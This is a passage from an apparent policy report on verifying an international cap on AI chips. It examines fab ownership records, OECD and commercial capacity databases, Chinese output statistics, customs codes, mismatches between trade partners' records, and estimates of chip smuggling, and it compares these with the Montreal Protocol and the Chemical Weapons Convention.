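Even with location as the main rule, the parties would want to know who owns each fab, both for the matching reports and to estimate breakout. Company registers often name the wrong owner. A nominee may hold shares on someone else's behalf, and the register shows only the nominee. Even accurate entries can mislead when there are several layers of companies. Nexperia's Dutch company, based in Nijmegen, owns its main Chinese subsidiaries outright, so a search for the immediate owner of the Chinese business finds the Dutch company, which itself has a Chinese owner.

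Companies can also use separate names to hide connections between fabs. Patel and colleagues describe a network of fabs that Huawei controls under other names, many of them missing from the American list of restricted companies. One, Pengjin, was building a plant across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. In another case, an automated track carried wafers between two SMIC fabs that regulators treated as separate. SemiAnalysis pieced the network together from satellite pictures and company information, and its chart of how the companies are related is incomplete. For a location count, two buildings with a wafer track between them are best treated as one site, even if they are registered separately.

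Official statistics on foreign-owned companies can't fill the gap because they are too coarse to isolate a fab that makes AI dies. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the sales and employment of foreign-owned businesses by industry, but it groups semiconductors with other electronic components and withholds figures that would reveal a single firm's data. China's statistical yearbooks separate foreign companies from those with investors in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which would put Samsung and TSMC in different groups, but they report both groups only for electronics manufacturing as a whole, from phones to chips.

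New American rules make companies do some of this work. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters of advanced chips must keep records of whether a foreign data centre has checked its customers for direct or indirect ownership or control by Chinese and certain other entities. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must resolve the matter before going ahead. An inspectorate could similarly treat a fab's declaration as incomplete until the operator had documented its full chain of ownership.

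Commercial databases record who runs which fab, but their buyers cannot always publish that information. The OECD builds its production figures from such data and is not allowed to release any breakdown that would disclose information about individual firms. It also warns that the databases probably understate capacity in China, where companies report late and reveal little.

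## Reading production statistics and finding their gaps

The database behind the OECD's *The chip landscape* is still the fullest public account of the world's fabs, so an analyst estimating a state's production today would probably start there. China is not a member of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, so the OECD has to learn about Chinese fabs from outside, as everyone else does.

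### What the database records

The OECD lists 1,433 fabs. In September 2025, 1,326 of them were in production, 53 were under construction and 54 were planned. The OECD's main source is World Fab Watch, a quarterly list from SEMI, the trade association of the companies that supply chipmakers. It also uses two lists from TechInsights and its own desk research, which draws on company accounts, press reports and interviews with experts. SEMI's list dates from the third quarter of 2025, but the TechInsights lists date from September 2024 and the summer of 2023, so some entries may be two years older than others. A fab also counts as "in production" from its first run of test wafers, well before it can deliver chips in volume.

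Each record follows a classification in the OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers* (2024), which sorts chips into logic, memory, analog and others, and describes fabs by what they can make and how much. Kotasthane (2024) summarizes that paper in *Chips, Nodes and Wafers* and lists the fields, which cover the fab's location, owner, status, business model, chip types, process technology, wafer starts per month and cleanroom size. No field records how many wafers the fab actually made, or its yield.

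That omission follows from how the OECD set up the project. Officials from 38 economies discussed the database's principles. One principle the OECD lists is to leave out any subject on which data do not exist, and another is to put availability ahead of detail. These principles make sense for a statistical office that depends on industry's goodwill. An inspectorate would have to decide first what it needs to know and then oblige states to supply it.

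For AI chips the most useful category is advanced logic, which the OECD defines as logic chips on processes finer than 20 nanometres. It states capacity in 200-millimetre (8-inch) wafers, but today's advanced logic fabs all use 300-millimetre (12-inch) wafers. Dividing by 2.25, the ratio of the two areas, gives the number of wafers that an inspector would find on the factory floor:

| Advanced logic capacity, by location of the fab | 8-inch equivalents a month | 12-inch wafers a month |
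|---|---|---|
| Taiwan ("Chinese Taipei" in OECD usage) | 1.55 million | about 689,000 |
| United States | 0.84 million | about 373,000 |
| China | 0.39 million | about 173,000 |

The category is broad enough to include both TSMC's 3-nanometre lines and 16-nanometre lines that are several generations older. The OECD publishes narrower bands, one below 6 nanometres and one from 6 to 22, but they mix logic with memory, and most of the capacity in the second band is memory. Neither set of figures shows how many 7-nanometre logic wafers China can make, which is close to what matters for Huawei's AI chips.

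### How far capacity is from output

Wafer starts per month, as the OECD uses the term, measure a fab's capacity without accounting for yield or the type of chip being made. The figure is only an upper limit on the fab's output of AI chips unless an analyst also knows those two things and how much of its capacity the fab is using.

China's wafer capacity sets a very high ceiling on its AI chip production. A capacity of 173,000 wafers a month comes to about 2.1 million a year. If every wafer carried sixty H100-sized dies, half of the dies worked, and each working die had a quarter of an H100's computing power, China could make more than 15 million H100-equivalents a year. Nobody thinks it makes nearly that many, since these fabs also make phone processors and many other chips. But a treaty cap of 500,000 a year would be about one-thirtieth of the ceiling, so the capacity figure could not show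 whether China was complying.

Published utilisation rates are of limited help in estimating chip production. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) puts capacity utilisation in 2025 at 74.4 percent, but that figure covers all larger industrial companies, including cement works and carmakers. Applying it to SMIC's most advanced lines would be a guess. Commercial research is more specific to chipmaking. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* advertises a measurement of the gap between foundries' capacity and production, but even a good estimate of a foundry's total output would not separate AI dies from the rest.

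A fab's business model helps a little in identifying which fabs could make AI chips. A foundry can make any customer's design, while a company that makes only its own chips can make AI chips only if it designs them, at least until it changes its business. The OECD has classified capacity by business model for the fifty largest manufacturers, which own 82 percent of the world total. Several Chinese companies that make their own designs and plan to expand are not among the fifty.

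The memory figures have a similar problem. The OECD lists 4.58 million wafer starts a month of "commodity memory" for Korea, 2.37 million for China and 2.21 million for Japan, all in 8-inch equivalents. This category combines DRAM with flash, so Samsung's flash plant in Xi'an counts toward China's total just as a DRAM plant that could supply memory for Huawei would. Even a separate DRAM figure would not show how many dies went into high-bandwidth memory stacks.

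The OECD's database covers only plants that process wafers, so it omits packaging altogether. The OECD plans to extend the database's coverage, and a commercial list of assembly and test plants is already on sale. According to EMSNow's *SEMI and TechSearch International Release 2025 Edition*, SEMI and the consultancy TechSearch record each plant's status, owner, location and capabilities. Inspectors could use such a list to decide where to go, but not to find out how many AI chips left each plant.

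Leaving out packaging also makes fab figures harder to interpret. An AI chip's logic and memory often sit on an interposer, a thin base of patterned silicon that is made in a fab. Kotasthane notes that TSMC has moved some packaging equipment into its fabs for this reason. Some of the wafer capacity used for AI chips therefore produces interposers rather than logic or memory dies.

### The split by owner

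The OECD's *The chip landscape* groups its advanced-logic figures by fab location and does not break them down by owner. One chart does split each economy's total capacity between domestic and foreign companies, and the OECD concludes that domestic companies own most of the capacity in the five largest producing economies. But that chart combines all chip types, so China's many fabs for power and analog chips account for far more of the Chinese total than the few that could make AI dies.

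For China, an analyst can try to separate Chinese-owned from foreign-owned capacity by hand. As far as is publicly known, the only sizable foreign-owned advanced logic fab there is TSMC's in Nanjing, with a planned capacity of 20,000 12-inch wafers a month. Subtracting that capacity leaves about 153,000 wafers a month for Chinese companies, if the database records Nanjing at its planned size. This is harder to do for the United States because TSMC is still adding capacity in Phoenix, so the number to subtract changes from quarter to quarter.

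Even the owner column in the commercial lists is unreliable. STMicroelectronics, which makes chips for cars and industry, is incorporated in the Netherlands and has its legal headquarters in Switzerland, but its largest fabs by capacity are in Singapore, followed by France and Italy. According to the OECD, it appears as Swiss or Italian in most of the commercial lists. This matters little for AI chips, which STMicroelectronics doesn't make, but a treaty that counted capacity by owner would have the same problem wherever a vendor had guessed the owner's nationality.

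### Errors in the records

The lists also disagree about what individual companies can make. The OECD compared the logic processes that Samsung's foundry business advertises with those in the two commercial databases:

| Source | Samsung's logic processes, in nanometres |
|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

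Only the 3- and 28-nanometre processes appear in all three sources. Some of the disagreement may be about names. Below about 16 nanometres, process names reflect marketing as much as measurement, so two vendors could list the same production line as 8 and 10 nanometres. Naming does not explain why SEMI lists no Samsung process coarser than 28 nanometres, when Samsung advertises four. For GlobalFoundries, SEMI omits three processes that the company says it offers and includes two that the company does not mention, one of them at 9 nanometres. The 9-nanometre entry is hard to explain because GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes that fine in 2018.

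SEMI records only one process per fab, which is probably a bigger problem. It usually lists the finest process the fab can run and counts the fab's whole capacity under it. A hypothetical fab with 30,000 wafer starts a month, 10,000 at 7 nanometres and 20,000 at 28, would then add 30,000 to the advanced-logic total, three times the true figure. TechInsights lists several processes per fab with a rough share for each, which would prevent this error if the shares were accurate.

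The OECD finds that 96 percent of the 48 fabs able to make advanced logic make nothing else. If that is true, errors of this kind are rare at the 20-nanometre boundary. But the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the same records, and a list that gives one process per fab will make mixed fabs look specialised.

The chip type is blank for many fabs. After setting aside research and pilot lines, the OECD could assign 810 fabs to at least one type and left out 375, nearly a third. Most of those are probably small or old plants that have nothing to do with AI, since a modern advanced fab costs billions of dollars and attracts attention, but an inspectorate would still have to check. The OECD also counts the full capacity of a fab with more than one type under every type, so adding up the categories overstates total capacity. For example, a fab with 40,000 wafer starts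 that can make both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each category.

The OECD declines to give a margin of error for national totals because many entries are vendors' informed guesses rather than measurements, which would make statistical confidence intervals meaningless. It is right, but the lack of a margin is a serious problem for a treaty. If an inspectorate found 200,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in China instead of 173,000, it could not use the database to determine whether the difference was ordinary error or a sign of concealment.

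Comparing vendors' lists does not solve this, because the vendors may rely on the same press reports. The OECD's contracts prevent it from publishing entries for individual fabs, but the inspectorate could buy the lists and look them up. It would then need the vendor's consent before showing an entry to the state that disputed it.

### Capacity missing from the Chinese figures

The OECD's figures probably understate Chinese capacity, partly because manufacturers have little reason to reveal it while other governments accuse them of overcapacity and restrict their access to tools. The OECD adds that vendors have sometimes updated their lists only after the press reported on a new Chinese fab. SemiAnalysis had the same difficulty tracing the fabs that Huawei controls under other names.

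Overlooking a single Chinese advanced logic fab of average size would understate capacity by an amount equal to 18 percent of the published total. The average such fab in the database has capacity for 72,000 8-inch wafer equivalents a month, or 32,000 12-inch wafers. The error from assigning each fab only one process has the opposite effect, since it overstates capacity at the finest processes. There is no good reason to assume that the two errors cancel out.

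Analysts often add planned fabs to existing capacity to see where a state is heading, but companies everywhere postpone and cancel them. In Malaysia, ams-Osram began building a fab in 2022. A vendor listed it in 2023 as highly likely to start up, but the company scaled the project back in 2024. In September 2025, the OECD data on upcoming capacity still included Vedanta in India, whose chip venture with Foxconn had collapsed two years earlier. A treaty that based production limits on such forecasts could give a state an allowance for fabs that it never builds.

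### China's count of chips by the piece

China publishes its own output figure, which at first sight is what the OECD lacks. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reports that the country made 484.28 billion integrated circuits in 2025, 10.9 percent more than in 2024. Growth has since accelerated. *China's integrated circuit output rises 23.1% in first half* (Zheng, 2026) gives a figure of 279.8 billion for January to June 2026, or more than 1.5 billion a day. By the end of October, the year's total was 497.6 billion, already more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s electronics manufacturing revenue rises 21.4% as AI demand supports growth* (2026).

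These figures are counts of pieces, so a processor for training AI models counts the same as the chip in a remote control. In 2025, China made a million integrated circuits about every 65 seconds. If it made a million AI chips that year (a round number for illustration, not an estimate), they were two in every million of the total. The bureau publishes the annual figure in units of 100 million with one decimal place, so the last digit stands for 10 million chips, and the whole year's production of AI chips would be lost in the rounding.

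A state that turned its advanced fabs over to AI chips could even report lower output, because the statistics count pieces and AI dies are larger. A 12-inch wafer fits roughly 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres, or about 60 dies as large as the H100's. If a fab switched 10,000 wafers from phones to AI, it would make 600,000 AI dies but 5.4 million fewer pieces overall, before allowing for yield. For the same reason, a 23 percent rise in the number of pieces is not evidence that AI chip production grew by 23 percent, even though Chinese officials credit demand from AI for much of the growth.

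The annual table does not separate chips by process, type or owner. It covers only industrial companies above a minimum size, which for the electronics industry is 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) in yearly revenue, according to CGTN (2026). Any company that makes AI chips in quantity will be far above that threshold.

It is also unclear where in the country, and at which production step, a chip is counted. China Electronics News' *开局之年，多地以政策厚植半导体产业发展沃土* (2026) reports that the inland province of Gansu became one of the leading regions for integrated-circuit output in 2025. Gansu is not known for advanced fabs, but its government is building up the city of Tianshui as a base for packaging and testing. The city's best-known chip company, 天水华天科技股份有限公司, packages and tests chips, and its annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), lists growing competition in that business among its main risks. The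 most likely explanation is that chips are counted where they are packaged. If so, Chinese output would include dies that TSMC made in Taiwan and a Chinese plant packaged, but exclude Chinese dies packaged abroad.

Provincial figures are narrower, but they can still combine the output of several companies. CEIC's *China Industrial Production* includes a monthly series for Anhui, where the memory maker CXMT is based, which shows output falling from 950 million pieces in December 2024 to 779 million in March 2025. Anhui also has a large foundry that makes display chips, and the series does not show which company's output fell. It also does not show whether a stack of eight memory dies would count as one piece or eight.

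Server output might be the better official figure to watch. China made 5.97 million servers in 2025, up 12.6 percent, according to the same communiqué. At eight chips per server, a million AI chips would fill 125,000 servers, or about 2 percent of that output. This share is small, but it is ten thousand times the same chips' share of the piece count. The bureau does not list AI servers separately in that table, but it could do so without revealing any company's designs, and a modest first agreement might include this step.

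### What an inspectorate would still have to obtain

The OECD concludes that current commercial data cannot answer the main policy questions about chips, even though those questions concern shortages and dependence, which require less precision than verifying a treaty limit. The European think tank interface, also writing in the context of shortages and dependence, has argued that governments are bystanders to the supply chain and will struggle to collect and interpret such detailed data, so they should press industry to do the monitoring. Unlike those governments, an inspectorate would have a legal right to request the data. It could not leave the monitoring to industry alone, because the companies whose output the treaty limits would then be checking themselves.

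Most of the data missing from public sources does exist. A fab tracks every batch of wafers through hundreds of steps, and its managers know its yield because their profits depend on it. The table shows what an inspectorate would need and how much of it existing sources supply.

| What an inspectorate would need | Best existing source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location and status of every fab | SEMI, TechInsights | Some Chinese fabs, at least until the press reports them |
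| Owner of every fab | SEMI, TechInsights | Reliable ultimate parents |
| Advanced logic capacity | OECD, by economy | Public figures for single fabs, and a margin of error |
| Capacity at each process within a fab | TechInsights, as rough shares | Measured wafer numbers |
| Wafers started and finished | Commercial estimates for foundries | Plant records |
| Share of wafers that carry AI dies | None | Order and design records |
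| Yield | None | Test records |
| High-bandwidth memory | None; the OECD groups DRAM with flash | Number of working stacks |
| Packaging plants | SEMI and TechSearch | Number of AI chips packaged |
| Finished AI chips | None; China's official count mixes all chips | A separate count by model |

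## Reading consumption and trade statistics and finding their gaps

A state that makes no AI chips can still hold a great many of them, because it can import them. To estimate how many chips a state takes in each year, an analyst can borrow a measure that economists use for steel and oil, called apparent consumption:

$$C = P + M - X - \Delta S$$

Here $P$ is production, $M$ is imports, $X$ is exports and $\Delta S$ is the increase in unsold stocks over the year. Economists call $C$ "apparent" consumption because nobody observes it directly. They calculate it from the other four quantities, so every error in those ends up in $C$.

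Suppose a state makes 200,000 AI chips in a year, imports 500,000, exports 450,000 inside finished servers, and adds 50,000 to its warehouse stocks. Its apparent consumption is 200,000 chips. An analyst who overlooks the chips inside the exported servers would get 650,000.

The word "consumption" fits chips badly because they are not used up when they run, as oil is when a power station burns it. Each year's consumption of AI chips therefore adds to the installed stock. It is also unclear which country consumes a chip.

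### Purchase, assembly and final use

Suppose an American cloud company buys an AI chip, a factory in Mexico builds it into a server, and the server goes to the company's data centre in Malaysia. The chip would count towards the United States in statistics on purchases, Mexico in statistics on assembly and Malaysia in statistics on final use, but these statistics often have the same name.

According to IC Insights, China has been the largest "consuming" country for chips since 2005. Its figure for the Chinese market appears to count chips where they are assembled into products. A phone processor that a factory in Zhengzhou solders into a phone for a customer in Berlin would count as Chinese consumption. As a measure of the AI chips in China, the figure could be too high because it would include chips that Chinese factories mount in servers for export, or too low because it would miss chips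 that arrive inside servers built elsewhere.

The US government seems to use "consumption" differently. President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) puts American consumption at roughly a quarter of the world's chips. It does not define the term, which probably refers to final use, since relatively little of the world's electronics assembly takes place in the United States. The proclamation also imposes a tariff on goods "entered for consumption", which in customs law means only that the importer has cleared them into the country, even if it then ships them abroad.

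Verifying a cap on installed capacity requires data on final use, which for an AI chip means the data centre where it runs. Apparent consumption approximates final use only if the export figure includes every chip that left the country inside another product, which is hard to establish from customs records.

### One chip's path through customs

Customs offices classify goods by the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that nearly all trading countries share and to which each country can add its own digits. An AI chip's code changes as it moves toward a data centre. For example, the dies for a Blackwell chip made at TSMC's fab in Phoenix travel to Taiwan for packaging, normally under the code for processors. The high-bandwidth memory arrives from South Korea under the code for memory chips. The packaged chip is again classified as a processor, but once it is mounted on a circuit board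 it is classified as a part or unit of a computer, and once it is inside a server it is classified as a computer.

| Form | Usual code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Unpackaged logic die | 8542.31 | Dies for phones, cars and household appliances |
| High-bandwidth memory | 8542.32 | Memory for phones and laptops |
| Packaged AI chip | 8542.31 | Most other processors and controllers |
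| Board carrying AI chips | 8471.80 or 8473.30 | Gaming graphics cards, laptop circuit boards |
| Server | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers, many desktop computers |

None of these codes isolates AI chips. In UNCTAD's *ICT goods categories and composition (HS 2022)* (2025), a United Nations list of technology goods, 8471.80 covers computer units that do not fit three other codes, and 8473.30 covers computer parts other than covers and carrying cases. Counting units does not help much either, because a server counts as one unit whether it contains eight AI chips or none.

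The United States has a narrower ten-digit code for graphics processing units (GPUs), which include Nvidia's AI chips. Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, an unofficial copy of the American export codes, gives the unit of quantity as the number of chips. The code includes gaming GPUs and excludes Google's AI chips, which are not GPUs. It also misses most of the trade. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that American imports under this code are far smaller than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. They think the likely reason is that the GPUs arrive already mounted on cards or in servers.

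These four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, therefore add up the three codes for boards, parts and servers. By this measure, world trade in AI-related goods came to more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65 percent from a year earlier. They acknowledge that the total includes some goods unrelated to AI and omits some that are related. It also counts a chip twice if the chip enters Mexico on a board and then the United States in a server.

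Other economists define AI-related trade much more broadly. The World Trade Organization's definition covers about 100 product lines, starting with raw silicon. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* describes how Michael Waugh used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes by their relevance to AI. His list includes cooling and electrical equipment. Such lists are useful for studying how the AI boom affects trade, but they do not help an inspectorate count chips.

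Putting dollar values from these codes into the formula can produce negative apparent consumption, as it does for Mexico. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) puts Mexico's imports under the three codes at $11.0 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Mexico's exports under the same codes equalled 5.4 percent of its GDP, or about $24 billion on a quarterly GDP of about $450 billion. Mexico makes no AI chips, so with production at zero its apparent consumption would be minus $13 billion. The result is negative because processors, memory and other parts also enter the country under other codes, and a finished server is worth more than its parts. An inspectorate can avoid this problem by counting chips instead of dollars, provided that someone records how many chips each board and server contains.

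American customs has come close to writing a code for AI chips. Since 15 January 2026, importers of goods under the three codes have had to check them against technical limits to determine whether a 25 percent tariff applies. The test uses the speed of the chip's memory and its "total processing performance", or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

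A chip qualifies if its TPP is between 14,000 and 17,500 and its memory moves between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. A second pair of limits applies to faster chips. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered. These narrow limits exclude many of the most important AI chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 but its memory is too slow, and a B200's TPP, at more than 30,000, is too high. The codes also leave out loose chips. Still, the rule is evidence that customs can sort servers by the chips inside them. A treaty could use the same method with a minimum performance but no maximum, and require importers to declare the number of chips.

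### When exports and imports disagree

Every shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. An inspectorate could compare the two, and a state that wanted to hide an import would have to persuade its supplier to hide it too. But the records often disagree even when nobody is hiding anything.

In July 2025, the American and Taiwanese customs services apparently put the same goods under different codes. The United States recorded $8.94 billion of imports from Taiwan under the server code, 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded only $3.86 billion of exports to the United States under that code. The difference of $5.08 billion would buy about 17,000 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, containing 135,000 AI chips. Most of it disappears when the three codes are added together, which gives $12.92 billion in the American records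 and $13.28 billion in the Taiwanese ones.

Adding the codes together works less well in other months. In February 2025 Taiwan recorded $7.32 billion of exports and the United States recorded $5.27 billion of imports. Some shipments leave in one month and arrive in the next, so longer periods are more reliable. Over the first seven months of 2025 the totals were $61.5 billion and $59.4 billion, a gap of about 3 percent. That is small for trade statistics, but it equals the value of about 50,000 AI chips at $40,000 each. Even with good records and no evident motive to mislead each other, the two governments reported totals that differed by more than the one percent that a strict treaty might need.

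The gaps can be much wider when goods pass through a transit hub. Exporters usually report the last destination they know of, while importers usually report where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese company sends servers to Hong Kong and a dealer there forwards them to Shenzhen, Taiwan reports an export to Hong Kong and China reports an import from Taiwan. Both entries are correct, but they don't match. An analyst who adds Hong Kong's imports to mainland China's may count the servers twice. Many countries also include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports, so the two values can differ even for a direct shipment.

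Chips can be invoiced in one country and shipped to another. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in one financial year Singapore was the billing location for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue but the shipping location for only 2 percent. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so some $21 billion of goods billed to Singapore went elsewhere. Large companies often centralise their invoicing there for ordinary reasons. But an estimate of Singapore's chip imports based on Nvidia's billing figures would be nine times the actual figure, and it would omit the customers elsewhere who received the other goods.

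### Smuggled chips

Trade records contain some traces of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, which is fewer than 450 chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the amount of smuggling.

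The best current estimate of the whole trade is about a thousand times larger. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power for AI, estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press reports about chips that left the legal supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's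 sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI allows that none of those may have gone to China.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the wide range comes from. If $A$ is the quantity in the allegations, $r$ the share that really reached China and $d$ the share of all smuggling that investigators detect, then the total is

$$S = \frac{A \times r}{d}$$

With $A$ at 282,000, $r$ at one half and $d$ at one quarter, the total is 564,000. If investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, the total falls to about 176,000, and if they detect only 10 percent, it rises to 1.4 million. Epoch AI's own result for this route has a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based its central guess for the detection rate, 25 percent, partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

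The second method estimates sales by dealers inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise to find customers. Epoch AI used journalists' interviews to estimate the number of dealers and the volume each handles, then multiplied the two to get a median of about 700,000. The two methods agree fairly well, but the evidence for both may include some of the same chips.

Earlier estimates are lower and also have wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000, and that smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS work into 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000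 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI also used part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

For a treaty, the range matters more than the median. Epoch AI's upper and lower figures are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, which is more than two and a half years of production under a cap of 500,000 a year. An inspectorate that drew up China's opening inventory from trade records and smuggling estimates would start with that much uncertainty. China could reduce it by declaring the smuggled chips. Doing so need not break Chinese law, but it would expose the supply routes, and the companies that own the chips would be unlikely to volunteer.

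### Stockpiles and chips bought abroad

Many of China's foreign chips arrived legally before an export control took effect. The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, banned Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia soon offered versions with slower connections between chips, the A800 and H800, which it could sell to China until October 2023. CSIS reports that Nvidia's sales to China over those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, though this includes chips that few customers used for AI. Nvidia later designed the H20 for the Chinese market. According to Epoch AI, China had imported nearly $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, by the time the United States restricted it in April 2025.

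Buyers who expect a control stock up first. According to Federal Reserve data, imports by China and Hong Kong under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $12.1 billion in April. De Soyres and colleagues attribute the surge to buyers bringing purchases forward. Unless an analyst knows how many of those goods went into warehouses, $\Delta S$ in the formula is a guess, and China would appear to have used twice as much hardware in March as in February. The same thing would probably happen while governments negotiated a chip treaty, because states would have good reason to import before the counting began. The opening inventory would therefore have to include chips still in their boxes.

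One company can hold chips from all these sources. The AI developer DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s, according to SemiAnalysis figures that CSIS quotes. The H100s could not have entered China legally. The estimate relies on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek has said only that it trained its V3 model on H800s. If the figures are right, import records would cover at most 50,000 of the 60,000 chips and would not identify the buyers.

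Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. A subsidiary in Malaysia can buy or rent servers there, and engineers in Beijing can run them over the internet. Malaysian customs should record the import and Chinese customs has nothing to record, so both countries' statistics can be complete without showing who uses the chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves these chips out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes capacity that Chinese users reach remotely, and estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chips abroad and chips made by Chinese companies account for most of it. Chinese import data are right to omit chips located abroad if a treaty assigns chips to the state where they are located, but they cannot be used to count those chips if it assigns them to the owner's state.

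### The Montreal Protocol and CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, set legal limits on apparent consumption. It defines a state's consumption of a chemical as production plus imports minus exports, and each party reports those quantities every year. The formula leaves out stocks, so a party that exports a large amount from its warehouses can report negative consumption for the year.

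One of the chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. By 2010 the Protocol had banned nearly all production, and the parties were reporting almost none. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues announced that worldwide emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, or roughly a quarter. They could calculate this from air samples because CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a known rate:

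$$E = \frac{dB}{dt} + \frac{B}{\tau}$$

Annual emissions of CFC-11 equal the yearly change in the total amount in the atmosphere plus the amount that breaks down each year. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of about fifty years. The amount in the air was still falling, but more slowly than it would have if production had stopped. Old foam also leaks CFC-11, so researchers had to rule out a sudden increase in leakage before they could infer new production. In 2019, another team used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China. China stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell.

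The reports had not revealed the CFC-11 production, because a chemical that is secretly made and sold within one country adds nothing to reported production, imports or exports. An AI chip that a state secretly makes and installs at home would also be missing from the figures, and no trading partner's records could contradict the state's declaration. Scientists detected the CFC-11 production because the gas escaped into air that anyone could sample, and even then the discovery took about six years. Chips emit nothing comparable, and ten thousand hidden H100s could finish a prohibited training run in days. A chip agreement could borrow the Protocol's definition of consumption, preferably with a term for stocks, but it would need inspections and other evidence from inside the state to test the production figure.

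### Mismatched declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on paired trade records, as a chip treaty might. Each party declares how much of certain industrial chemicals it exported to and imported from each of the others, and the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), compares the two sides. In the declarations for 2023, the OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to require a match, or 70 percent, involving 89 states. The share was almost the same for 2019, at 71 percent (581 of 817), according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

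Declarations can fail to match because only one of the two states declares the transfer, or because both do but the amounts differ by more than the treaty's threshold. Confusion over the name of a chemical can also cause a mismatch. In an example from the OPCW (2022), one state declares exports of 55 tonnes of one chemical and 11 tonnes of another, and its partner declares imports of 20 and 32 tonnes. The first chemical alone shows a discrepancy of 35 tonnes, although the totals, 66 and 52 tonnes, differ by only 14. The American and Taiwanese server figures differ in the same way.

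The parties did not agree on what "import" meant until 2008. They then decided that, for these declarations, it means the physical movement of a chemical from one state's territory, or another place under its jurisdiction or control, to another's, as the WTO recounts. A chip agreement would benefit from similar wording from the start. Under that definition, chips that Nvidia invoiced to Singapore would count as imports there only if they were shipped there. But a common definition is not enough, because 15 years after the decision the declarations of most large chemical transfers still did not match.

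Nobody has shown that the 567 discrepancies conceal weapons programmes, and because discrepancies are so common, a single one is weak evidence of cheating. The OPCW's inspections of chemical plants suggest that careless paperwork is common. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance in their 200 inspections in 2024, but after 108 of them they recommended adding information to the declarations. These inspections covered plants rather than shipments, so they cannot show whether the mismatched transfers were legitimate.

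If the exporter's and importer's reports disagreed for 70 percent of chip shipments, a state could hide a diversion among the honest mistakes. The parties declare chemicals as yearly totals by weight, but chip makers can give each packaged chip its own serial number, and the exporter and importer can both report the numbers in every shipment. A discrepancy would then point to particular chips, which an inspector could ask to see.

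## Converting wafer output into chips and computing power

Finished chips are identified by serial number, but a fab records its output in wafers. To check declared chips against those records, an inspectorate has to calculate how many chips could have been made from the wafers. It starts with the number of AI wafers (wafers that carry AI dies) and works out, in order, the number of gross dies (all complete dies, working or not), good dies, and working packaged chips, and then the chips' computing power in H100-equivalents.

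### From wafers to good dies

The usual formula for the number of gross dies on a wafer is

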